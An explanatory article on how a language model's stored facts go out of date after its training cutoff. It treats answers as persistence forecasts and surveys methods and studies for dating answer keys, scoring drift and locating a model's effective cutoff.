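# Measuring how a language model's knowledge goes out of date after its training cutoff

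## Why a frozen model's answers are forecasts

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next. Training it on an enormous body of text (web pages, books, news, code) adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called weights. Whatever the model can say about the world without outside help comes from those weights. When training stops, the weights stop changing, and the model is frozen. Its cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.

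Developers mostly don't keep training a model on new text, though in principle they could. In their paper on *LLMLagBench*, a test that locates models' cutoffs using news questions with known dates, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give two reasons: updating a large model is often impractical, and adding new material bit by bit can damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Major updates are therefore rare, and newer knowledge usually comes with a new model.

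A model's training cutoff is already months old when the model is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026. Anthropic has promised not to retire the model before 9 June 2027, when its training text will be more than sixteen months old. The wait before release can be shorter, as with Claude Fable 5.1, whose page lists a June 2026 cutoff and a release on 1 September. But the gap keeps growing while a model stays in use. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says Claude Opus 3's training data ended in August 2023, and *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as 5 January 2026, so the last people to use it through Anthropic did so twenty-eight months after the cutoff. Nobody can retire a model whose weights are free to download, so its gap can grow even longer. A newer model also doesn't always have a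 later cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5.1.

Many products now let a model search the web before it answers, and the cutoff matters much less when the search is good. But the model usually decides whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions drawn from news of 17 and 18 November 2025, which to their knowledge was later than the cutoffs of all the models they tried. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but only 77–82% of the rest. Mistral Small searched on 20% of all the questions. These models are no longer current, each was tested on each question only once, and the researchers sorted the questions by cue after the fact, so the exact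 gaps deserve little weight.

Ordinary questions about changeable facts rarely indicate that the answer may have changed. "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?", for example, contains no date. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, likewise observe that models struggle to decide when to fetch outside evidence without an explicit signal. The November 2025 questions were about fresh news, for which the models had no stored answers. Models may well search less often when they have an old answer stored, but that experiment did not test this. Some users also have no access to search, because an administrator can switch it off.

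### The implicit forecast

Suppose a user asks in December 2026 who a team's head coach is, and the model answers from its weights that X is. The answer is in the present tense, but the model has no evidence about anything that happened after its cutoff. The answer is therefore in effect a prediction that X still has the job, or an *implicit forecast*. It has the same form as what meteorologists call a persistence forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's.

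The forecast's *lead time* is the time between the model's cutoff and the moment someone asks the question. We measure it from the effective cutoff, the date after which tests show the model's knowledge declining, which can be well before the cutoff the developer states.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by treating a fact as a function of time, where $a(f, t)$ is the true answer to question $f$ at time $t$. If the model's cutoff is $\tau$, the fact has drifted when $a(f, \tau) \neq a(f, \text{now})$. A persistence forecast gives $a(f, \tau)$ as the current answer, so it fails on exactly the facts that have drifted. The forecast becomes right again if a fact changes and then changes back, as the answer to "who is the US president?" did between 2020 and 2025.

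Real models do not always make even a persistence forecast, which repeats whatever was true at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues give an example from Llama 2, an open model by Meta with a September 2022 cutoff. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it answered Thomas Tuchel; the right answer was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, so this answer was already wrong at the cutoff. A persistence forecast would have named the coach as of September 2022. That would also have been wrong by 2026, but on a fact that had not changed since the cutoff, giving an older name would have made the model wrong where a persistence forecast was right.

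A model's answer works as a forecast because it carries no date and is presented as true at the time of reading. A 2019 almanac makes no such claim about 2026, since the year is on its cover and readers can allow for its age. There is also some evidence that models treat a year near their training cutoff as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was in the past tense or in the present or future. Across 13 models, the year at which they switched from the past tense was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. Putting a different year in the prompt changed the year that models stated when asked (94.6% success) but rarely changed the year implied by their verbs (1.7%). Because the test measured verb tense and not factual knowledge,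 it does not prove that a date in the prompt leaves factual answers unchanged, but it suggests that telling a model today's date may correct outdated answers less than expected.

Pęzik and colleagues describe an outdated answer that could cause harm, unlike a wrong answer about a football coach. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether blood lead levels of 15 µg/dL (micrograms per decilitre) in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The model relied on older US workplace standards, which tolerate higher levels, and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. According to *LLMLagBench*, 15 µg/dL had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. Meta states a December 2023 cutoff and released the model in July 2024, so the model was already out of date on this point at release. The older standard might still have been the relevant law for a factory in Ohio, since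 a European limit does not replace an American one, but for a factory in Poland the advice was out of date and less protective.

### An early test: facts that changed after training

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues at Google (2021) studied what models do with facts from beyond their training period. They used Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, to build 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries, each tied to a year from 2010 to 2020. They chose facts that change over time, such as who plays for or coaches a team and who chairs an organization. They then trained T5, a Google language model, further on news articles from 2010 to 2018, and tested it on those years and on 2019–20.

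The paper compares three ways of handling time. The first trained one model on the articles without dates. The second trained nine models, one for each year, and used the 2018 model for later years. The third put the year in front of each text, as in "year: 2014". The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and runs here from 0 to 100.

| Training | 2010–18 queries | 2019–20 queries |
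|---|---|---|
| Articles without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front of each text | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Every version did worse on the later years. Dhingra and colleagues examined individual predictions and found that none of the models had predicted the facts that changed after the training period. Adding dates only helped the model carry unchanged facts forward. For example, when asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated model answered Janet Yellen, who had left in February 2018, while the dated model answered Jerome Powell, who had replaced her. The dated model's answer was correct because Powell, who was chair at the end of 2018, still held the job in 2019.

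In one apparent exception, the dated model gave the Brexit Party as Nigel Farage's party in 2019, though he joined it only early that year. The news was probably already in the model's training data, because Google had trained the original T5 on web text collected in April 2019.

These models were small by today's standards, and the result need not hold for every model. Some changes are public knowledge before they happen. For example, a president-elect has a date for taking office, and a club may announce next season's coach in spring. A model that uses such information from before its cutoff can beat persistence, but the 2021 models showed no sign of doing so.

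### Accuracy, skill and calibration

If a model's answers are forecasts, we can grade them the way meteorologists grade weather forecasts, with the share of correct answers as only part of the grade.

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right when the question is asked. *Skill* is accuracy relative to some simple rule. According to *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, skill is measured because easy-to-forecast weather alone may make forecasts more accurate. A model that names Juneau as the capital of Alaska two years after its cutoff is accurate, but anyone who assumed that nothing had changed would give the same answer. *Calibration*, which the guide calls reliability, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

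Dhingra and colleagues note that in twenty years Alaska's capital will very likely be the same, while its governor is nearly impossible to predict, so a well-calibrated model should be much more confident about the capital. When they moved the year in the query from 2019 towards 2029, the dated model's confidence in the 2018 answer fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had not. On a separate set of 86 handmade queries about the future, one of the undated baselines stayed equally confident throughout. Elbadry and colleagues, who tested six later models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, report that language models still give outdated answers with the same fluency and confidence as correct ones.

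Measuring how a model's knowledge goes out of date relies largely on two simple forecasting rules from meteorology and one idea from economics. A persistence forecast predicts that future conditions will be the same as present ones (Glossary of Meteorology, *persistence forecast*), and forecasters often use it as the standard to beat. A climatology forecast is based only on the long-run statistics of a place (Glossary of Meteorology, *Climatological forecast*), so it ignores today's conditions. A vintage, as *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2000) uses the term, is a snapshot of a dataset as it stood on a given past date. Examiners can use it to check what anyone could have known at the cutoff.

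### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers, which later calculations will reuse. An examiner asks a model 1,000 questions 18 months after its effective cutoff. That gap is realistic, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was still in service 21 months after its February 2025 knowledge cutoff. Every question had a known answer at the cutoff, and the questions fall into three groups by how quickly answers of that kind change.

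The measure of that speed is the *half-life*, the time after which half of the facts of a given kind have changed. Assume that in any group the same fraction of the surviving facts changes in every month. After one half-life, half are left; after two, a quarter. A lead time $t$ contains $t/h$ half-lives of length $h$, so the chance that a fact has survived is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With $t$ = 1.5 years, this gives:

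| Facts | Half-life | Survival at 18 months | Expected still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 years | 94.9% | 475 |
| 300 | 4 years | 77.1% | 231 |
| 200 | 1 year | 35.4% | 71 |
| 1,000 | mixed | 77.7% | 777 |

The formula assumes a constant rate of change for simplicity, but some facts are more likely to change at particular times. A governor with a fixed term is unlikely to be replaced until the term ends, and coaches tend to leave at the end of a season. The formula also doesn't account for facts that change and later change back.

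Even so, the table shows how much the result depends on the mix of questions. The fast-changing facts are a fifth of the set but account for 129 of the 223 expected changes. Averaging the half-lives first would give 11.4 years and a survival of 91.3%, which is far too high. One has to calculate survival for each group and then average the results.

Now the model sits the test and gets 66% right. Taken alone, that might pass for a fair result on questions a year and a half past the cutoff. But a plain list of the answers as they stood at the cutoff, read out unchanged, would be expected to score 77.7%. The model has fallen 117 answers short of a rule that involves no thought whatever, so its skill against persistence is negative. Luck is a poor explanation. If the facts change independently of one another, the 777 has a standard deviation of only about 11. (One election can change many facts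 together, which would widen that.)

So the passage of time cannot explain all of the model's failures. The model may never have learned some of the answers, and it may have declined to answer some questions. It may also have learned the right fact but fail to produce it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents this in open-weight models, where the newer fact can be recovered from the weights but the default response favours the outdated one.

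## Building a question set with dated answers

The worked example assumed a list of answers as they stood at the cutoff. Making such a list is harder than it sounds, and economists faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. Government statisticians publish a first estimate of a quarter's growth within weeks, then revise it for years as tax returns and censuses come in. An economist with a new forecasting method usually tests it on the revised figures. Beating the forecasts people made in 1977 then proves little, because the method used data nobody had in 1977.

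Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, built a data set to get round this. The data set, described in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, holds a vintage of the main US economic figures for every quarter from November 1965. Each vintage contains the figures an analyst could have looked up on the fifteenth of the quarter's middle month, in most cases going back to 1947. Interns typed much of it in from old printed reports, some of which didn't make clear when a number had become public. Croushore and Stark explain in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (2000) that whenever they doubted a date, they left the number out until they were sure.

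Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, lays such a data set out as a grid, with a column for each vintage and a row for each quarter. The last number in a column is the newest quarter's first release, and reading along a row shows what later became of a figure. This is the row for US economic growth in the first quarter of 1977, at an annual rate:

| Vintage | Growth | Reason for the change |
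|---|---|---|
| May 1977 | 5.2% | First release |
| August 1977 | 7.5% | Yearly revision |
| August 1978 | 7.3% | Tax returns and other new data |
| August 1979 | 8.9% | More new data |
| February 1981 | 9.6% | Major overhaul of the accounts |
| August 1982 | 8.9% | Minor change |
| February 1986 | 5.6% | Major overhaul |
| February 1992 | 6.0% | Major overhaul |
| February 1996 | 5.3% | Major overhaul, with a new method |
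| May 1997 | 4.9% | New data on wealth |
| May 2000 | 5.0% | Slight revision |

Revisions of this size also change forecasts. In *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Stark and Croushore (2001) used a simple model to predict growth from its recent values, running it on different vintages of data for the same past quarters. The forecast for the last quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%, depending only on the vintage.

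From 1965 to 1999, the effect of using revised data on growth forecasts averaged out. Their root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones, was 3.63 percentage points with revised data and 3.61 with the data available at the time. Inflation forecasts were more accurate with revised data, with an error of 1.35 points compared with 1.73. Stark and Croushore give the example of an invented analyst, Frank Forecaster, who tests a model on revised data for 1975–79 and gets an inflation error of 1.53 points. He is pleased because a published benchmark for the same years has an error of 1.90, but that benchmark is the same model run on the data available at the time.

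### First release or latest value

Anyone scoring a forecast has to choose which version of a revised figure to treat as correct. Stark and Croushore tried three: the latest value, the last value before a major overhaul (about every five years), and the value a year later. Croushore generally prefers an early release or the last value before an overhaul, because nobody can foresee new definitions. In 2008, US statisticians were considering whether to count research and development as investment from 2013, which would probably raise measured output. Croushore thought that no forecaster in 2008 would or should allow for this.

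For a language model, the choice of value depends on what the examiner wants to know. A test of what the model could have learned should use the value in circulation at the model's cutoff, which for a recent period is often the first release. FinDendro, a cutoff test discussed in the next section, uses first-release figures. A test of whether a user gets a good answer today should use the latest value.

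It also matters why the figure moved. Economists distinguish revisions that remove noise from revisions that add news. Write $x$ for the first release and $y$ for the final figure. If the first release is a faulty measurement, then

$$x = y + u$$

where the error $u$ has nothing to do with the true value. First releases then vary more than final figures, and the revision is partly predictable, since an unusually high first release will probably come down. If the first release is instead the best possible forecast from incomplete data, then

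$$y = x + e$$

where the surprise $e$ has nothing to do with anything known at the time. Final figures then vary more than first releases, and nobody can predict the revision.

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, tested this on estimates of US gross national product for 1975 to 1982 and found that the revisions were mainly news. Later estimates varied more than early ones, and the early estimates did not help to predict the revisions. With only 29 quarters of data, the test could have missed a weak pattern. The revisions were large enough that, when the preliminary estimate showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. By contrast, Croushore cites an earlier study that found mostly noise in revisions to the money supply.

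Revisions to facts about people and organizations can correct errors or reflect new information. A mistyped start date in a public database is an error, so it helps to give new entries time to be corrected before copying them into an answer key. A company's first profit estimate may be news, even if audited accounts later replace it. Waiting for the accounts gives the examiner a better number, but no model could have learned that number before the accounts came out.

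### Four dates for every item

To support these choices, each question needs four dates: the period the fact refers to, when it was published, when the examiner captured the source, and when the model gets the question.

The period a question refers to is easy to confuse with the date its answer was published. The first quarter of 2000 ended on 31 March, but the first estimate of US output for that quarter came out on 27 April, with revisions on 25 May, 29 June and 28 July. Someone whose knowledge stopped in mid-April could not have known the figure, although the quarter was already over. A test that sorts questions only by the period they refer to would put this question before the cutoff and count the missing answer as a failure of memory.

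The capture date matters because web pages and databases change without notice. If the examiner captured the source before asking the question, the answer key assumes that the answer has not changed since, so it may be wrong in the cases the test is meant to find, where the answer has changed. It is safer to capture the source again after the model has answered, and to keep the old copy.

Here are two sample records. The people, figures and publication dates are real, while the capture and question dates are illustrations.

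| | Office-holder | Inflation figure |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who chairs the US Federal Reserve? | What was average yearly US inflation in 1975–79? |
| Period it refers to | The day of asking | 1975 to 1979 |
| Answers | Janet Yellen, 3 February 2014 to 3 February 2018; Jerome Powell, from 5 February 2018 (no end date at capture) | 7.1% (November 1980 vintage); 7.0% (November 1985); 7.5% (November 1991); 7.7% (November 1995); 7.2% (August 1999) |
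| Published | Powell's nomination, 2 November 2017; his swearing-in, 5 February 2018 | By the date of each vintage |
| Source captured | 2 March 2018 | 15 August 1999 |
| Question asked | 1 March 2018 | 15 November 1995 |
| Right answer | Jerome Powell | 7.7% |

The inflation values come from Croushore and Stark. Someone who kept only the August 1999 value would mark an answer of 7.7% wrong, even though it was the official figure on the question's date.

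### Choosing the questions

The first choice is which relations to include. A relation is a kind of fact, such as "coaches" or "is the capital of". *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as time-sensitive only if it has a verifiable factual answer that can change with events. It also helps if a dated question has only one right answer at a time and there is a public record of when each answer began and ended. Questions about heads of government, chief executives, coaches and legal limits mostly meet these criteria, but a question about the best-known living novelist does not.

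Facts that rarely change also belong in the set. A model's errors on these facts don't come from outdated knowledge, so the examiner can use them to estimate how many errors the model would make even if no time had passed since its cutoff.

The questions should come from a list as it stood at the cutoff, before anyone knew which facts would change. The 1,000 questions in the worked example are expected to contain about 223 changes. If the examiner kept only those 223, the persistence forecast would score zero by construction, and a model that got a single one right would appear to have skill. Today's list of large companies would also be unsuitable, because it omits firms that have since merged or failed, and their facts changed the most.

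The examiner can still take extra items from the fast-changing groups in that list. The 500 slow facts in the example should produce about 25 changes and the 200 fast ones about 129, so each added fast fact gives far more information about how a model handles changed facts. The examiner then reweights the groups to the proportions of interest.

Those proportions should reflect what people ask, which is hard to find out because developers hold the logs. The choice of proportions can change the result considerably. If 80% of real questions concern the slow group, 15% the middle group and 5% the fast group (these shares are invented too), the expected share of answers still true at 18 months rises from 77.7% to 89.3%, with the same facts and half-lives. Page views could substitute for logs, but people look up a fact most just after it changes, so views from before the cutoff will understate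 how often people ask about changed facts. It seems best to publish the result for each group and let readers apply their own weights.

Answers should be dated by day rather than by year because they can change mid-year, sometimes with a gap between one and the next. Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell both chaired the Federal Reserve in 2018, so a question about who held the post that year has two right answers. On Sunday, 4 February 2018, the post was arguably vacant, as Yellen's term had ended and Powell had not yet taken the oath. An examiner can accept "vacant", accept an acting holder, or drop questions that fall within a few days of a change, but should choose the rule before seeing any model's answers. The question set should also list announcements separately, because the training data of a model with a December 2017 cutoff could include Powell's nomination. The model could then correctly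 answer a question about March 2018 without having seen any later data.

The last choice is the hardest to automate. When a source no longer matches its earlier copy, either the world has changed or someone has revised the record. A workable test is whether the old answer is still right for the old date. Yellen is still the right answer for January 2018, so the world changed. But for the growth of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 1973, only the record changed. Croushore traces the figure from 0.8% at first release to −1.1% in December 1980, then to −1.3% in July 1982, when officials corrected an error, and to −0.6% in December 1985, when they changed the base year.

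New definitions complicate this further, since the old and new values can both be right. In October 1999 US statisticians began to treat business software as an investment instead of an office expense, which raised measured growth over the previous two decades. A record should therefore name the definition along with the number. If an examiner counts corrections and redefinitions as changes in the world, the estimated half-life of the facts will be too short. Where possible, it is simpler to pick figures that nobody revises, such as the US consumer price index without seasonal adjustment. The price index for personal consumption, which the Federal Reserve watches closely, does get revised.

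### Models mix the versions too

Even with a careful answer key, a model's answer may not match any single published version of the data. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an April 2024 cutoff, for US economic figures going back to the 1940s, without web search. They asked for the first release of each quarter's growth figure in one set of prompts and the fully revised figure in another, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. They then found the mixture of the two published series that best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019.

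When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, the model's answers best matched a mix of 59% revised and 41% first release. When they asked for the first release, the best match was 66% first release and 34% revised. The request shifted the answers but never separated the two versions. They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because much of the training text that mentions growth figures doesn't make clear when it was written.

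An exact-match test would mark such a blended number wrong against either answer key, and calling it outdated would be misleading. The record should hold both values, and for this purpose the useful quarters are those where the two differ widely. The model was much closer on unemployment and yearly inflation, with typical errors for the 2010s of 0.07 and 0.15 percentage points, against 1.07 for quarterly growth. Those two series also fluctuate less, which makes them easier to get nearly right.

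Crane and colleagues also tested release dates. They told the model that it was 5 p.m. on a given day and asked for the latest month for which an indicator, such as consumer prices, had been published. They asked this ten times for each of 13 monthly indicators and each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. For each indicator, most answers named a month that was still unpublished on fewer than 7% of days. But those days differed between indicators, and on 20.2% of all days at least one of the 13 had this error in most answers.

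Most of the mistakes were near misses. The December 2014 jobs report came out unusually late, on 9 January 2015, and in the days before, the model treated it as already available, as it would have been on the normal schedule. The opposite mistake, naming an old month when a newer one was out, was more common overall. Crane and colleagues tried telling the model to name the newer month whenever it was at least 51% sure. This improved the answers on construction spending but worsened those on consumer prices.

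These errors matter for tests that simulate past forecasters, which are covered in the section after next. They are also a reason to take the publication dates for a question set from an archive rather than from a model. Crane and colleagues took their dates from ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of past data.

### What an undated key does to scores

Most commonly used question sets don't date their answers. Jiang and colleagues examined five of them, published between 2017 and 2023, which researchers still use to test whether models get facts right. They picked out the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and compared these with the official answer keys and the answers of eight models from 2023 and 2024.

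They define three measures, all as shares of the time-sensitive questions. The *dataset drift score* is the share for which the answer key differs from the current answer. The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share for which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong against the key. The *temporal alignment gap* is a model's accuracy against current facts minus its accuracy against the key.

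Misleading rates ran from about 8% to 24%, and were highest for the models that knew the most current facts. The gap could go either way, as three of the results show:

| Question set | Model | Right by the key | Right by July 2025 facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (2019) | GPT-4o mini | 23.9% | 37.0% | +13.0 |
| BoolQ (2019) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 57.6% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1% | 63.8% | +4.7 |

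On the time-sensitive questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama scores 11 points higher than Qwen under the old answer key, but Qwen scores 6 points higher when answers are checked against current facts. An undated key can give a model a higher score for being out of date. The error in a model's overall score is smaller, because time-sensitive questions make up only 2% to 20% of each set. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, it is about 1.3 points.

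The drift scores deserve less trust. Jiang and colleagues report that between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the time-sensitive keys were outdated, but neither figure fits their other results. GPT-4o mini matched both the key and the current answer on 60.7% of the BoolQ questions, so at most 39.3% of those keys can have been outdated. On Natural Questions it matched exactly one of the two on 35.1%, so at least that share must have been outdated, provided the automatic matching was consistent. Both doubtful scores also equal Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on current facts to two decimals, which suggests a copying error. The scores for the other three sets, from 28% to 37%, fit the rest of the data reasonably well. About a third is probably a fair estimate for all five.

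The "current" answers can also be out of date, because the search instructions allowed evidence that was not the most recent. Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 to be accurate. A drift score also can't distinguish an answer that has since changed from one that was wrong in the original key. The publication date of a question set is a poor guide to the age of its answers. SelfAware, for example, came out in 2023, but its questions come from considerably older collections, and its key still gives China as the most populous country, although the answer is now India.

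### The law in force on the day

Legal questions often need an older answer rather than the newest one, since courts generally judge an act by the rules that applied when it took place. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built 312 questions on German statutes around this principle, using a private website that keeps past versions of federal laws with the dates each was in force.

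In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk-driving suspect on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although a judge is available. The order was unlawful, but police have been allowed to order such samples themselves since 24 August 2017, so a model that applies today's law gets the question wrong. In another, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid only because a rule requiring a signed letter had lapsed on 1 January. In both questions, the date of the events is part of the story, and there is no warning that the law has changed.

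A language model drafted 697 questions, and legal experts kept 312. In some of the rejected questions, the amendment had changed only the wording of the law. In others, the outcome was the same under either version. Such questions look time-sensitive but don't test whether a model knows the current law. For any kind of fact, it is worth checking that the old and new versions lead to different answers.

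On the 115 questions about amendments after November 2024, ChatGPT-5.1 without outside sources reached a fully correct outcome 40% of the time, and its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached a fully correct outcome 24% of the time, partly because the prompt told models to rely only on supplied legal texts and to decline if they lacked information. No texts were supplied in this condition, and Claude declined 22 times. When a program read the date from the question and supplied only the provisions in force on that day, those rates rose to between 83% and 87%.

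Ordinary web search helped less than the date filter. On single-provision questions that needed an older version of the law, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of cases unaided, 64% with web search and about 80% with the date filter. Web search did not improve ChatGPT-5.2's results (47%, against 50% unaided). With web search, answers about events before late October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers about later events. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search results that favour the current text of a statute.

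## Finding where the model's knowledge ends

Lead time runs from the effective cutoff, so an examiner has to find that date before scoring any forecasts. The stated cutoff is easier to use but can be wrong by enough to change the result. Suppose the developer of the model in the worked example states a cutoff six months later than the effective one. An examiner who trusts the stated date calculates a lead time of 12 months instead of 18, and expects 83.5% of the old answers to still be correct instead of 77.7%. The model's 66% then looks 17.5 points worse than persistence instead of 11.7, because the examiner counts about 58 changes against it that happened after its knowledge ended.

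Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, not to mark exactly what a model could have seen. Some dates cover only pretraining, the main stage of training, and later stages can add newer material. Some developers give no date at all. Sources can also disagree about a model's cutoff. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024, while *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, lists June 2024.

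A model's weights may also contain facts from after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, for the date in 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That could have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. The release date is the only safe upper limit for what is in the weights, and the system prompt can add later facts.

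### Perplexity on dated documents

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term *effective cutoff* and one of the first ways to find it. They took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and saved a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various open models predicted each copy, using a quantity called perplexity. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of the $n$ pieces of a text, its perplexity is

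$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Text that resembles the training data has a lower perplexity. For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the most extreme 5% of results and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Every month contains the same articles, so the differences between months come from edits, not from the choice of topics.

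For some models the result was years too early. RedPajama, an open model from 2023, was trained on data that included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the public training data to find out why, and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in it dated from before 2023. Most of that older text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where a crawl from 2023 still contains many pages written years earlier. The software used to remove duplicates missed many copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. The training data of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

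Comparing two versions of the Pythia model supports this explanation. The usual version's training data deliberately repeats the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and the model's perplexity has a sharp minimum in that month. In the version trained without the duplicates, the minimum is earlier and less sharp. The number of copies from each period seems to matter more than the date of the newest copy. Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on closed models, but they could not verify those results without the training data, according to Marone, quoted in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

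The method has two drawbacks for starting a lead-time clock. It needs the probability of every piece of text, which many commercial services don't provide, and it measures familiarity with wording, which is only loosely related to knowledge of facts. A model trained on ten copies of a 2019 article and one copy of a 2022 article may assign a higher probability to the 2019 wording even if it can correctly state what changed. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, they got a date of May 2019. On the news questions described next, the drop for the chat version of the same model appeared at March 2023, and Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023.

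### Accuracy on dated news questions

Asking about dated events avoids both problems. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, or about seven for each week of news. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. The prompt tells models to reply "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2 against the reference answer, and its grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

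A changepoint algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the scores fall. It takes the scores in date order and cuts the series into segments, each with its own average. A common measure of misfit is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their segment's average. Extra cuts can only improve the fit, so the algorithm charges a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each one. It minimizes

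$$\sum_{j} C_j + \beta m$$

where $C_j$ is the misfit of segment $j$ and $m$ is the number of cuts.

For example, the eight invented scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 average 1 as a single segment, with a misfit of 6. A cut after the fourth score gives segments that average 1.75 and 0.25, with a total misfit of 1.5. If the penalty is 2 per cut, this cut is worth making because it reduces the misfit by 4.5. The best second cut would reduce it by only 0.25, so the solution has one cut.

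PELT finds the same cuts as an exhaustive search without trying every combination, which would take far too long on 1,713 scores. It goes through the scores in order, stores the best solution up to each point, and permanently drops any position that can no longer be the last cut in a best solution.

These are the results for three models:

| | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
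| Detected drops | November 2024, January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | September 2023 |
| Average score before the first drop | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| Refusals before the first drop | 6.5% | 28.7% | 5.9% |
| Refusals after the last drop | 77.0% | 95.1% | 32.2% |
| Developer's stated cutoff | November 2024 | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Cutoff the model gives when asked | October or November 2023 | April 2024 | September 2021 |

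Grok-4's two drops are only six weeks apart, so Pęzik and colleagues treat them as one boundary in late 2024, close to xAI's stated cutoff. Grok-4's self-reported cutoff is about a year too early (the paper gives it as October 2023 in one place and November 2023 in another). GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy falls ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff, and its self-reported cutoff is two years earlier than that. The model also continued to answer most questions about later events.

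Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 between the two drops and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model mainly on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer material. This is doubtful because at least eleven models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training at the same time. The questions may have become harder at that point, or a web archive that many developers use may contain less material from then on. Grok-4 shows no drop in February 2023, so the later questions were still answerable. December 2024 is the safer estimate of where Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge ends.

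One way to check whether the questions changed in difficulty is to give the same ones to people. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) did this with questions from a forecasting site. On average, the models' error (Brier score, where lower is better) rose from 0.11 before their cutoffs to 0.24 after, while human forecasters' error barely changed, from 0.232 to 0.243. The jump also came at a different date for each model (September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2), which harder questions would not explain.

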